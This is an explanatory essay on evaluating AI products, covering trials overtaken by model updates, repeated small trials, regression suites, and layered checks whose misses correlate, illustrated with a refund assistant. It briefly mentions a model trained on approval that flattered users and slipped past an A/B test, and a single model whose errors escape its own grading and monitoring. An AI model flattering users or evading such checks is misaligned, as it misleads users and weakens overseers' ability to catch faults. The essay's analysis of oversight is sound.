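AI products change within weeks, so they can change during a trial, which takes months. During the trial in Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model, so students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. Data collection ended on 10 December 2025, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economists' experiments. Ghahramani (2026) announced the result for Google DeepMind six months later, on 9 June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

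On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, open by default instead of requiring a click. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it. After the trial's lessons had ended, Khan Academy introduced a broader redesign that activates the tutor throughout practice. The trial showed what the redesign had to fix, but it can't show whether the redesign works.

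One response is to test a way of using AI instead of a particular model. Google and Fab AI deliberately let classrooms move to the new Gemini, as any school would, and they describe the lesson structure and the teachers as essential to the result. A school that copied the lessons with a newer model would have some reason to expect a benefit, and much more reason than a school that only bought the model.

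Another option is to run small trials repeatedly. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that teachers run short randomised trials and researchers combine the results as the product changes. Its first results, for a science tutor in British schools, were positive. But some students dropped out, the follow-up was short, teachers entered the test scores themselves, and the tutor's maker paid for the evaluation.

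A suite can also help apply an old trial's result to a new version. Suppose a trial shows that customers are better off with version A of the refund assistant than with the old web form. If the suite shows that version B is no worse than A, the shop has a reason to expect B to help customers too, without waiting for another trial. This works only if the suite measures whatever made A useful. If customers valued A mainly because it answered at once, and no task measures speed, a slower B could pass the suite without giving customers that benefit.

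### Do layers of checks catch each other's misses?

Every method misses some failures, so Anthropic recommends combining several, and compares them to layered slices of Swiss cheese. One method can catch a failure that another misses, but only if they don't both miss the same kinds of failure.

Suppose the suite misses 20% of faults and a human reviewer also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the reviewer adds nothing and 20% still get through. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation r between the misses, the share that both miss is

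m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

With r at 0.5, that comes to 12%, three times the figure that a team would calculate if it simply multiplied the two rates.

In METR's first comparison, the automated tests and the reviewer had different blind spots. Faults in documentation, formatting and the agent's own tests were about as common in attempts that passed the automated tests as in attempts that failed. The test result was therefore almost no help in predicting those faults, and a reviewer who looked for them added information, although 15 attempts are too few to measure the correlation between test results and faults.

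Some checks can fail together because they share a source of error. If the same language model writes the replies, grades them and monitors the live product, its misunderstanding of the refund policy can produce a wrong reply that both grading and monitoring miss. OpenAI's A/B test was a poor check on flattery partly because the company had already trained the model on the same kind of approval that the test measured.

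Layers can also weaken together. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rise in AI-written code also left reviewers with less time for each change. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end of the study, but He and colleagues note that research has only begun to evaluate such reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the public AI projects of 224 organisations and found that human review tends to decline as signs of automation increase. The evidence is mixed, however. AI-assisted changes typically had a review rate 8 percentage points lower than others, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap.

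A team can estimate how many faults its evaluation suite and monitoring both missed from the overlap in what they found. Suppose the suite finds 12 faults in a release and monitoring finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The suite found 6 of the 10 faults that monitoring found, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all faults, there were 20 in total. The two methods found 16 between them, so both missed 4. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The estimate assumes that the two methods miss faults independently. If both tend to find the same obvious faults, the estimate of missed faults will be too low.

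A fault in the refund to the customer who paid with a credit card and a gift card could get past nearly every check the shop has. The code compares only the total refunded. The model grader, the monitoring software and the colleague who reviews cases all read the same transcript, which doesn't mention how the customer paid. The customer leaves a good rating because they expect both refunds to arrive. Another check that reads the transcript would miss the fault too. Phoning 100 customers a month later to ask whether the money arrived where it should would provide information that the transcript lacks. If 3% of customers pay partly by gift card, the calls would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them.
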